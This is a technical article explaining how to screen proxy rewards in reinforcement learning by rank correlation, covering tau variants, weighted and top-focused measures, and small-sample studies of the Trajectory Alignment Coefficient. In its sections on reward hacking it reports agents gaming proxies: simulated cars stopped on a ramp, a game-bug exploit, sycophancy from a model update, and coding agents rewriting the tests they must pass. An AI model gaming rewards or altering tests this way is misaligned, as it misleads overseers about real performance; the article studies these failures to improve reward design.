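# Screening proxy rewards by rank correlation with the true objective, and what small samples allow

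## What a reward screen has to decide

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A designer has to choose what the reward measures, but the things a computer can easily measure at every step are seldom the things the designer cares about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system that ought to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers optimise clicks or watch time. Here well-being is the *true objective*, which only a laborious or trusted evaluation can measure (elsewhere that might be an expert's ranking or a task score). Clicks are a *proxy reward*, the measurable signal that training would maximise in its place.

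Screening by rank correlation checks a proxy reward before training starts. The designer ranks a set of behaviours by the proxy and again by the true objective, then measures how closely the two rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

### Policies, returns and reward hacking

The learning system, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. Its *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is one run through the environment, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

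G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy can produce many different trajectories, so its value is the average return over all of them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a toy driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. It therefore scores higher than staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked than accept one crash in ten trips.

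With language models, the policy is the model that writes the responses, and the proxy is often a *reward model*, a second model that scores each response to a prompt and is commonly trained on human preferences. Developers can train the language model to raise that score, or leave it unchanged and use *best-of-N*, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Both methods optimise the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger N makes a strong response more likely to turn up, but may also make it easier to find a response that scores well because of an error in the reward model.

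*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines *reward hacking* as optimising a proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines poor performance relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when the trained policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Data from the reference policy's behaviour are also used to measure the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

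*Regret* is a different quantity, the true return lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true objective. Suppose the reference policy has a true return of 5 and the best possible policy has 10. A proxy that leads to a policy with a true return of 7 gives a regret of 3 without hacking. If the policy's true return is 4 instead, the regret is 6, and this counts as hacking because the policy does worse than the reference.

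The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists present-day cases, including wordy answers, flattery of the user, and coding agents that rewrite the tests they have to pass.

### Three faults in a traffic reward

Pan and colleagues' clearest example is a traffic simulation in which cars merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The true objective is a short average commute with little acceleration, since hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy can miss this objective in three ways.

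A proxy reward can contain the right terms in the wrong proportions, which Pan and colleagues call *misweighting*. For example, a proxy might count both commute time and acceleration but penalise acceleration too lightly, permitting more emissions than the designer would accept.

A proxy can also use a different measure of the same concept, which is an *ontological* misspecification. For example, average velocity can be substituted for average commute time, since both describe congestion. When Pan and colleagues trained small neural networks on velocity, the cars on the ramp merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks scored higher on the proxy by stopping the cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so the average velocity went up. The average commute got much longer because the passengers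 on the ramp remained stuck there.

The third fault is *scope*. The proxy measures the right kind of thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets. In the simulator, the corresponding proxy measured velocity only near the merge.

None of these faults necessarily lowers the true reward. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies across four environments (traffic, a COVID-response simulation, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid), and training on five of them lowered the true reward. Those five were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological proxies and the only scope error. Nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the faults by danger. Whether a proxy does harm also depends on how hard the agent optimises it. In a separate experiment with the Atari game, training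 on a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised the true reward, but further training lowered it. Most of the proxies that led to hacking correlated positively with the true reward.

A smaller example shows when a wrong weight matters. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans any of three rooms. The attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, while the proxy counts every room as 1. The proxy never ranks one choice of rooms strictly above another that is truly worth more. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), although their true values are 2.5 and 3. The error in the weights is now large enough to reverse the order of one pair of behaviours, so an agent that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms gains proxy reward and loses true reward. Such a pair is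 called *discordant*. Kendall's tau compares the number of discordant pairs with the number of *concordant* pairs, which both measures rank in the same order.

### The decision and its two errors

A designer usually has several proxies, called *candidates*, to choose from. Muslimani and colleagues describe a typical case in which an engineer writes the reward functions and a domain expert can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it as a formula. Training a policy on every candidate and inspecting the results takes a lot of compute and time. Instead, the expert ranks a few *items*, which may be trajectories, responses or whole policies, and the engineer checks each candidate against that ranking. The number of items, n, is small because the expert's time is limited, and Muslimani and colleagues used 12 in their study.

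For each candidate the designer can then train on it, reject it, or collect more rankings before deciding.

If a screen wrongly accepts a proxy that leads to bad behaviour, the designer wastes a training run and, if nobody notices, deploys a policy with high regret. OpenAI has described a case involving an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company considers often useful. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its review process did not catch the problem. In the terms of the traffic example, this looks most like a misweighting, and one that a check of the new signal alone could easily miss.

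A wrong rejection discards a proxy that would have worked. For the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues tried a proxy that rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks trained on it flew better, survived longer and collected more points, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. Some agents also found a bug that kept the plane motionless, so the proxy was not entirely safe. A sensible designer might have rejected it at once, since the game also gives points for destroying enemies. The designer may then end up with a worse candidate, spend weeks writing another, or fall back on a sparse reward that arrives only when the task is complete, which current algorithms struggle to learn from.

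A team can discover that it wrongly accepted a proxy by measuring the true objective after training, but it will almost never discover that it wrongly rejected one, because nobody trains the policy that would reveal the mistake. A team that learns only from the mistakes it discovers will therefore tend to keep making its screen stricter.

How strict the screen ought to be depends on the two costs. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that a candidate is bad. Let A be the cost of a wrong acceptance and B the cost of a wrong rejection. Training on the candidate then has an expected cost of pA and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, so training is the cheaper choice when

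p < B / (A + B).

If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the designer should train only when p is below one in ten. If training takes few resources and someone will inspect the policy carefully before anyone uses it, the two errors may be about equally bad, and p need only be below one half. Collecting more rankings is worthwhile when they could plausibly move p across the threshold and the expected harm they prevent outweighs the effort of collecting them. A rank correlation is only evidence about p, and with a dozen items it may be weak evidence.

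### Why the screen compares order

Comparing candidates by how close their rewards are to the true ones is impossible in many applications because there are no true numbers. An expert can say which of two trajectories is better but not that one is worth 7.3. Even when true numbers exist, choosing the candidate with the closest rewards is misleading.

The scale of a reward function is arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every return by 100 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that the distance between two reward functions can therefore be a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. A reward function can be arbitrarily far from a large positive multiple of itself, although both rank all policies identically. Two reward functions can also be very close and rank policies in opposite orders, as happens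 when a reward function is scaled down to nearly zero and compared with its own negative.

Engineers also change the numbers on purpose, to help an agent learn. If the only reward comes at the end of a maze, they may add small rewards for progress along the way. *Potential-based shaping* is a way of doing this without changing the task. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as a rough estimate of how close it is to the exit, and then adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

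r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory nearly all of the additions cancel. Each intermediate state contributes its potential once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, with the same discount both times. For a trajectory of T steps from state s₀ to state s_T, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write the result as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

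A small example with γ = 0.9 shows how different the rewards can look. Two trajectories start in state A, which has potential 20. One passes through B, with potential 0, and the other through C, with potential 50. Both end at a goal with potential 0.

| Trajectory | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → goal | 0, 10 | 9 | −20, 10 | −11 |
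| A → C → goal | 0, 5 | 4.5 | 25, −45 | −15.5 |

The original and shaped rewards have little in common at individual steps, but shaping lowers the return of both routes by exactly 20, so the route through B is still better by 4.5. A screen that compares only the order of the returns gives the two versions the same result.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition to the reward may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment. Muslimani and colleagues extended the result from the best policy to the whole ranking, provided the ranked items share a starting state or a distribution of starting states. This condition is easy to violate. For example, if the table included a third trajectory that started in a state with potential 0 and had a return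 of 1, shaping would leave its return at 1 and move it from last place to first.

Trajectories that stop early cause similar trouble. If the second route breaks off at C, its original return is 0 and its shaped return is 25, because the potential of C has not yet cancelled. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every terminal state. The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Many newer methods revise the added reward during training and need further conditions. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews these methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

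Comparing only the order of returns discards the sizes of the differences, which matter when a policy mixes several outcomes. The driving reward ranks the three single trips correctly, with the safe trip first, the parked car second and the crash last, so its tau on those three items is 1. But it also ranks the policy that crashes one time in ten above the parked car. If the crash had a return of −100 instead of −50, that policy would be worth 9 − 10 = −1 and would rank below the parked car, where most people would put it. Both rewards rank the three single trips the same way, so they can be distinguished only by a ranking that includes the risky policy.

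## Computing Kendall's tau and choosing among rank measures

The toy driving task of Muslimani and colleagues has four items when the risky policy is added to the three single trips. The safe trip is first and the crash is last in both the reward's ranking and a person's ranking, but the risky policy is above the parked car in the reward's ranking and below it in the person's. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings one pair of items at a time, and four items form six pairs.

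| Pair | Better by the reward | Better by the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe trip, risky policy | safe trip | safe trip | concordant |
| safe trip, parked car | safe trip | safe trip | concordant |
| safe trip, crash | safe trip | safe trip | concordant |
| risky policy, parked car | risky policy | parked car | discordant |
| risky policy, crash | risky policy | risky policy | concordant |
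| parked car, crash | parked car | parked car | concordant |

Five pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In general, n items form N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If P of them are concordant and Q are discordant, the simplest version of the coefficient is

tau-a = (P − Q) / N.

If there are no ties, Q is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent items that turns one order into the other. In the driving example, one swap is enough. Each swap changes tau by 2/N, which is 0.33 for four items and 0.03 for twelve. The highest possible tau below 1 is therefore 0.67 for four items.

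### Ties

Ties are common in reward screening. An expert may be unable to separate two trajectories, and a reward that arrives only on success gives every failed trajectory the same return. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the versions of tau differ in what they do with it. Take six items with these scores:

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
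| Proxy score | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A comes first on both scores, so its five pairs are all concordant. B ties with C on the true score and forms concordant pairs with D, E and F. C ties with D on the proxy, and both form concordant pairs with E and F. E and F are in opposite orders on the two scores. Of the 15 pairs, 12 are concordant, 1 is discordant and 2 are tied.

Tau-a keeps all 15 pairs in the divisor and gives 11/15 = 0.73. Tau-b shrinks the divisor to allow for ties:

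tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here X is the number of pairs that only the proxy ties and Y is the number that only the true objective ties. Both are 1, so tau-b is 11/√(14 × 14) = 0.79. Muslimani and colleagues use this version, under the name Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, to compare a reward function with an expert's preferences. A third measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, leaves out every tied pair and divides by P + Q, which gives 11/13 = 0.85.

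The gap between the three can be much wider. The table below adds two cases, again with six items each. In the first, the true objective has no ties and the proxy rewards only the best item. In the second, the true objective is pass or fail, three items pass and three fail, and the proxy ranks every pass above every fail with no ties.

| Case | P | Q | Tied | tau-a | tau-b | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
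| Worked example | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Proxy rewards only the best item | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 1 |
| True objective is pass or fail | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |

Gamma is 1 for a proxy that gives no information about five of the six items, so gamma means little unless the number of ties is reported with it. Tau-b reaches 1 only if the proxy and the objective tie exactly the same pairs, so a proxy with no ties cannot score above 0.77 against this pass-or-fail objective, even if it ranks every pass above every failure. If a proxy gives every item the same return, as a sparse reward does on a set of failures, tau-a is 0, while tau-b and gamma are undefined because their denominators are zero.

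A reported tau is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the variant. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a robot's reward from camera images and checked its predictions with Kendall's tau. They print the formula for tau-a but add that their implementation takes ties into account, which leaves the variant unclear. The choice matters for one test task, closing a drawer, which the model had not seen in training. When the robot moves at random in this task, its true reward is almost always zero, so most pairs are tied, while the model's predictions vary. Tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47 on the task, which Krack and colleagues attribute to the nearly constant true rewards. Some of the fall may therefore reflect how ties were treated rather than errors in the order.

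### Tau as a share of correct pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly, a = P/N. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so Q = N − P and

tau = (P − Q)/N = (2P − N)/N = 2a − 1.

The driving reward orders five pairs in six correctly, so its tau is 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 0.67. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means that 50% are, the share that coin flips would get right on average.

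With ties, the identity depends on how accuracy counts them. Counting each tied pair as half correct gives an accuracy of 13/15 in the six-item example, and 2a − 1 is then 0.73, the same as tau-a. Leaving tied pairs out gives 12/13, and 2a − 1 then equals gamma. Many tests of reward models use a stricter rule. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward model credit only if it scores the preferred response strictly higher, so a tie in the proxy counts as an error. Under that rule the accuracy is 12/14, because one pair has no preferred item, and 2a − 1 is 0.71, which matches none of the three coefficients.

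The identity also requires accuracy and tau to be computed on the same pairs. Krack and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs that could come from different trajectories and whose true rewards differed by at least 0.01, but they measured tau within single trajectories. On the drawer-closing task, the accuracy was 0.51, which would correspond to a tau of 0.02, but the reported tau was 0.47.

### Pearson's r and Spearman's rho

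The two best-known alternatives to tau are Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient, and Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. All three fit a general formula of Kendall's, which Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, uses to compare rank measures. For each pair of items i and j, let aᵢⱼ be the difference between them on the proxy and bᵢⱼ the difference on the true objective. Then

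Γ = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² × Σ bᵢⱼ²).

Γ is Pearson's r if "difference" means the difference in score, Spearman's rho if it means the difference in rank, and Kendall's tau if it means only the sign of the difference (1, 0 or −1). When there are ties, this last version is tau-b.

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line and requires meaningful numbers for both variables. Spearman's rho requires only ranks, but it treats every step in rank as equally large. Kendall's tau requires only knowing which item in each pair is higher on each variable.

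A single extreme item shows how much this matters. Suppose a car makes four safe trips and one that ends in a crash:

| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | −50 |
| Proxy score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | −50 |

The proxy ranks the four safe trips in exactly the wrong order, and on those trips alone all three coefficients are −1. With the crash included, Pearson's r is 0.996, Spearman's rho is 0 and Kendall's tau is −0.2. A designer who screened by Pearson's r would accept this proxy, although a policy that maximised the proxy would choose the worst of the safe trips. If the crash scored −5,000 on both the proxy and the true objective, r would be even closer to 1, while rho and tau would stay the same. The crash still raises rho and tau, because it is an easy item that both the proxy and the true objective rank last, which adds four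 concordant pairs.

Driving rewards that give large penalties for rare crashes produce heavy-tailed returns, meaning extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. Lombardo cites earlier work on heavy-tailed data in which Spearman's rho usually varied less from sample to sample than Pearson's r. This lower variability is useful when an expert can rank only a dozen items.

Rank measures are also unaffected by any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order. If five items have true scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and proxy scores 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, then rho and tau are both 1 but Pearson's r is only 0.76. Taking logarithms of the proxy scores would raise r to 1 without changing their order.

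This holds only for transformations of the final scores, because transforming the reward at each step can change the ranking. For example, rewards of 3 and 3 give a higher undiscounted return than rewards of 5 and 0 (6 versus 5), but squaring each reward reverses the order (18 versus 25). Similarly, if the items are policies, the designer has to average each policy's untransformed returns before ranking, since transforming the individual returns first can change which policy has the higher average.

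Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau usually agree on whether one ranking is better than another, but they weigh errors differently. If six items are numbered from best to worst, a proxy that moves the best item to the bottom produces the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1. A proxy that makes only local mistakes might produce 3, 2, 1, 5, 6, 4. Each order has five discordant pairs, so tau is 0.33 for both, but rho is 0.14 for the first and 0.60 for the second because it depends on the square of each item's displacement. A designer who considers one large displacement worse than several small ones may prefer rho. The two coefficients also have different scales. The driving example has a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.80, so an acceptance threshold chosen for one does not apply to the other.

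Tau has two practical advantages for screening rewards. It converts directly into the share of pairs ranked correctly. Muslimani and colleagues also point out that tau-b works even if an expert has compared only some of the pairs, whereas rho needs a rank for every item.

### Measures that weight the top of the list

Tau counts a mistake between the two best items the same as a mistake between the two worst, which can be misleading on a long list. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by number of incoming links and by PageRank, the measure behind Google's early search engine. The two rankings had nearly the same pages at the top, but their tau was only 0.75. Most of the disagreement came from obscure pages, and among pages with one or two incoming links tau was 0.31.

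The highest tau in his comparison, 0.92, was between two measures with completely different top pages. One began with the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II, and the other with a rural district in Iran. The two measures agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages, which was enough for a high tau even though one ranking was useless at the top.

Weighted tau deals with this by giving each pair a weight and comparing the total weight of the concordant pairs with that of the discordant ones:

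weighted tau = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / weight of all pairs

Weighted tau commonly weights a pair at ranks i and j by 1/(i + j), so the pair at ranks 1 and 2 counts 1/3 and the pair at ranks 5 and 6 counts 1/11. The designer must also choose whether to take these ranks from the true ranking or the proxy's. Suppose a proxy puts the worst of six items first and leaves the others in the correct order, as it would if that item were a behaviour that exploits the reward. Plain tau is 0.33. With weights from the true ranking, weighted tau rises to 0.53, because the misplaced item is at the bottom of that ranking. With weights from the proxy's ranking, it falls to 0.09. The proxy's ranking is clearly the better source of weights for detecting reward hacking, because optimisation leads towards whatever the proxy puts first.

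Some versions combine weights from both rankings. Lombardo notes that multiplying these weights works badly on long lists, because an item at the top of one list and the bottom of the other then gets almost no weight. Adding the weights avoids this. But with any combination that depends on both rankings, the average score for random orders can differ from zero, so a score of zero no longer means the rankings are unrelated. Lombardo proposes a correction that moves this average to zero and keeps the ends of the scale at −1 and 1.

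Two other top-weighted measures come from research on search engines. *Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) calculates the share of items that the two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then adds up these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) assigns each item a gain based on its true quality, divides the gain by a number that grows with the item's position in the proxy's list, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the ideal order.

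Ma and colleagues used both measures, along with Spearman's rho and weighted tau, to compare two rankings of six reward models. The first ranks the models by accuracy on their benchmark, which tests whether a reward model prefers responses that suit a particular user. The second ranks them by the quality of the responses each one selected from 16 candidates. Listed in benchmark order, the models came 1st, 5th, 3rd, 4th, 6th and 2nd in the selection test. Nine pairs are concordant and six are discordant, so plain tau is 0.20. The next table compares the scores for these six models with each measure's values for identical, random and reversed orders of six items, calculated from the formulas printed in the paper.

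| Measure | Six reward models | Identical order | Random order, on average | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.26 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted tau | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| RBO (p = 0.8) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| NDCG | 0.92 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A random order has an average NDCG of 0.70, so the benchmark's 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. This version of NDCG uses gains of 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the best model contributes about two thirds of the ideal total. Any order that puts it first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse. The benchmark ranked the best model first but the second-best last, and that error barely affects the NDCG. RBO and NDCG are not correlations, and a designer who uses them should report what a random order would score.

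Top-weighted measures make sense when the proxy will select from existing options, as in best-of-N or choosing one of several trained policies, because only the items it ranks near the top have a chance of being selected. They are less suitable for an agent that learns from scratch, because it starts with poor behaviour and needs a reward that can distinguish bad from slightly less bad. Krack and colleagues found a much lower tau on the trajectories of random policies than on those of experts, and they point out that the random ones are crucial early in training. A designer training an agent from scratch should also calculate plain tau, preferably separately for good and bad behaviour.

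### The size of the errors

No rank measure accounts for how much a mistake lowers the true objective. In both lines below, the proxy swaps the two best of four items and ranks the other two correctly.

| True scores, best first | Tau | True score lost by choosing the proxy's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 99, 10, 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100, 10, 5, 0 | 0.67 | 90 |

Spearman's rho, weighted tau and RBO are also the same in both lines. So is NDCG if its gains depend on ranks, as they do for Ma and colleagues, but it can differ between them if the gains depend on the true scores. Pearson's r also uses the sizes of the scores, but it is sensitive to outliers.

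Another option is to replace the sign of each comparison with a smooth function. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this in Soft-TAC, a measure designed for training reward models. For each pair of trajectories, Soft-TAC takes tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the proxy's returns, and flips the sign if the expert prefers the second trajectory. It then averages over all pairs. With α = 1, a correctly ordered pair contributes about 0.1 if the returns differ by 0.1 and nearly 1 if they differ by 3. As α grows, every pair approaches 1 or −1, which brings back the ordinary coefficient. Because Soft-TAC uses differences in the proxy's returns, not the true returns, it would give the same result for the two lines in the table if the proxy's returns were the same.

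If true scores are available, grouping the pairs by the true difference between their items and calculating the accuracy for each group is more informative. Krack and colleagues did this with rewards that run from 0 to 1 for each task. Their model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7, but its accuracy fell for larger differences. They explain that two images can look almost alike while their rewards are far apart, for example just before and just after an object slips from the robot's gripper. An expert who can only rank the items could still mark each preference as slight or strong, so that the designer could check whether the discordant pairs are mostly slight preferences.

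## Choosing the items to rank and the reference ranking

Before calculating any of these measures, a designer has to decide what to rank and where the true order will come from. Both decisions can change tau more than the choice of formula does. A tau of 0.8 across twelve items means something different depending on whether the items are trajectories, trained policies or reward models.

### Trajectories, policies and reward models

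To screen a candidate before training, the designer usually ranks trajectories, or responses if the system is a language model. Here n is the number of trajectories, and each candidate has its own tau. A high tau means that the candidate orders these particular trajectories much as the expert does.

A designer can also rank trained policies by running each one many times and comparing the order of their average proxy returns with the order of their average true returns. More runs make the averages more precise, but n is still the number of policies. Each average includes both good and bad outcomes, so this ranking also covers cases like the driver who crashes one time in ten. A high tau shows that the proxy can pick out the better of several existing policies, for example when a team has to decide which saved version from a training run to deploy. It does not show how a new policy would behave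 after training on the proxy.

If the items are reward models, one ranking orders them by their scores on a test and the other by the results of using them to train policies or select responses. The number of reward models is n, which was six in the *Personalized RewardBench* comparison. A high tau is evidence that the test is a good screen in general, though any single reward model with a high score may still be a bad one. Calculating tau requires first using every reward model for training or selection.

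One project can contain several of these rankings, which makes them easy to confuse. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs rewards for a racing game. In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions, a filter keeps the five with the highest tau against the preferences collected so far, and training produces five policies. A second model, which can process video, then picks the better policy in each pair. The five policies form ten pairs, but n is 5 because the items are the policies. When the team later tested the filter, the items were the reward functions.

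### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies tau-b to pairs of trajectories that a person has compared, including pairs they judged equally good. For each pair, the designer calculates the expected return of each trajectory under the candidate reward and checks whether the order matches the person's preference.

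Suppose a person prefers both trajectory 1 and trajectory 2 to trajectory 3, but never compares 1 with 2. If the candidate orders 1 and 3 correctly but 2 and 3 wrongly, the coefficient is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The definition also covers probability distributions over trajectories, such as the one a policy produces. Muslimani and colleagues assume the person's preferences are transitive, meaning someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

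The coefficient depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. Suppose one trajectory receives a reward of 9 at the first step and another receives 10 at the third. Without discounting, the second has the higher return. With γ = 0.9, its return falls to 8.1, so the first ranks higher. The designer should therefore use the same γ for screening as for training.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that rescaling a reward leaves the coefficient unchanged. If every reward r becomes αr + β, with α positive, then the return of a trajectory that runs forever becomes

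G′ = αG + β/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant to the reward at every step preserves the order of trajectories of equal length, because all their returns change by the same amount. The order can change if trajectories end at different times. Without discounting, adding 1 to every step raises the return of a three-step trajectory from 3 to 6 and that of a ten-step trajectory from 2 to 12, reversing their order.

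For shaping, the items must also share a distribution of starting states, because shaping lowers the expected return of an infinite trajectory by the average potential of its starting state. If two items have different distributions, some potential will reverse their order. Suppose policy A always starts in state X and has an expected return of 6, while policy B starts in X half the time and in Y otherwise, and has an expected return of 4. Giving X a potential of 6 and Y a potential of 0 subtracts 6 from A's return and 3 from B's, which leaves A with 0 and B with 1. The proof for any two different starting distributions likewise assigns a positive potential only to the states where A starts more often than B, and makes it large enough to outweigh the original gap in returns.

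The condition applies to each pair separately, so an expert can compare two trajectories from one starting state and two more from another, but not one from each. Short clips cut from the middle of longer runs usually start in different states, so the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between them.

### How many trajectories are enough

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient in Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, when the agent is not hungry.

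The team took 54 reward functions, including 31 that people had written in an earlier study, and calculated the coefficient of each on 1,200 trajectories. They then did the same on much smaller samples and used Kendall's tau to compare the two sets of 54 scores. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size. The last column below converts the average tau into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

| Trajectories in the sample | Average tau with the scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation | Pairs of candidates in a different order |
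|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

These figures compare rankings of the 54 candidate reward functions, not of the trajectories. The table measures how stable the candidates' order is from one sample to another. It doesn't measure the accuracy of any single coefficient, since the results would be the same if every candidate's coefficient were 0.2 too high on the small samples. It also involves no training on the candidates.

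The result for 12 trajectories is probably optimistic, even as a measure of stability. A designer draws only one sample, and a sample one standard deviation below the average has a tau of 0.72, with about 14% of pairs in a different order. The 54 candidates include rescaled versions of the same rewards, which always get equal scores, so fewer than 54 are distinct. The true order came from the task's own metric, without the mistakes a human expert would make. The test also used only one very small game. Twelve trajectories might be enough to discard the worst candidates in a game like this, but 25 looks much safer.

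### Choosing and tuning rewards with the coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues also asked 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. The researchers showed them a ranking of 12 trajectories and said it came from a domain expert, though the task metric had again produced it. The correct choice was the reward function that led to better policies when the researchers trained agents on both. With only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories, participants chose correctly 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a diagram of the rankings as well. Both improvements were statistically significant.

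Most of the choices were between a reward that worked to some extent and one that failed. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better reward averaged about 30 to 52. The best possible policy averages about 96. The coefficient clearly helped people avoid the rewards that failed. But only one pair, with averages of 39 and 31, resembled a choice between two usable rewards, so the study provides little evidence on whether the coefficient helps with finer decisions.

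In their 2026 follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues gave eleven practitioners a harder task, which was to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and marked the better landing in each. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave the clips, and six also saw the coefficient, which updated after every change. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. The agents' average success rate was 0.63 for the six participants who saw the coefficient and 0.20 for the five who didn't (p = 0.042, one-sided).

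The standard errors were 0.18 and 0.20. In a group of five people, one complete success and four complete failures would produce an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. The result is encouraging, but one or two more successes in the group without the coefficient could have removed most of the difference. Tuning was also slow in both groups, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

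Because of that labour, the same paper introduces Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the coefficient, to learn a reward automatically. The usual training method, cross-entropy, penalises a pair more as the model's returns move further in the wrong direction. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, so a few mislabelled or impossible pairs have less influence. In Lunar Lander, rewards learned with Soft-TAC led to a success rate of 0.70, against 0.50 for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor were the differences in two other simulated control tasks, Reacher and Hopper. Soft-TAC did clearly better at learning a fast driving style in Gran Turismo, where its agents' best laps averaged 271 seconds, against 278 for cross-entropy, though the preferences in that test came from lap times rather than people.

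The Hopper results also show how much a learned reward can miss. Although each annotator's ratings supplied about 5,700 pairs, policies trained on the Soft-TAC rewards reached an average return of only 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the environment's own reward.

### The coefficient in place of training

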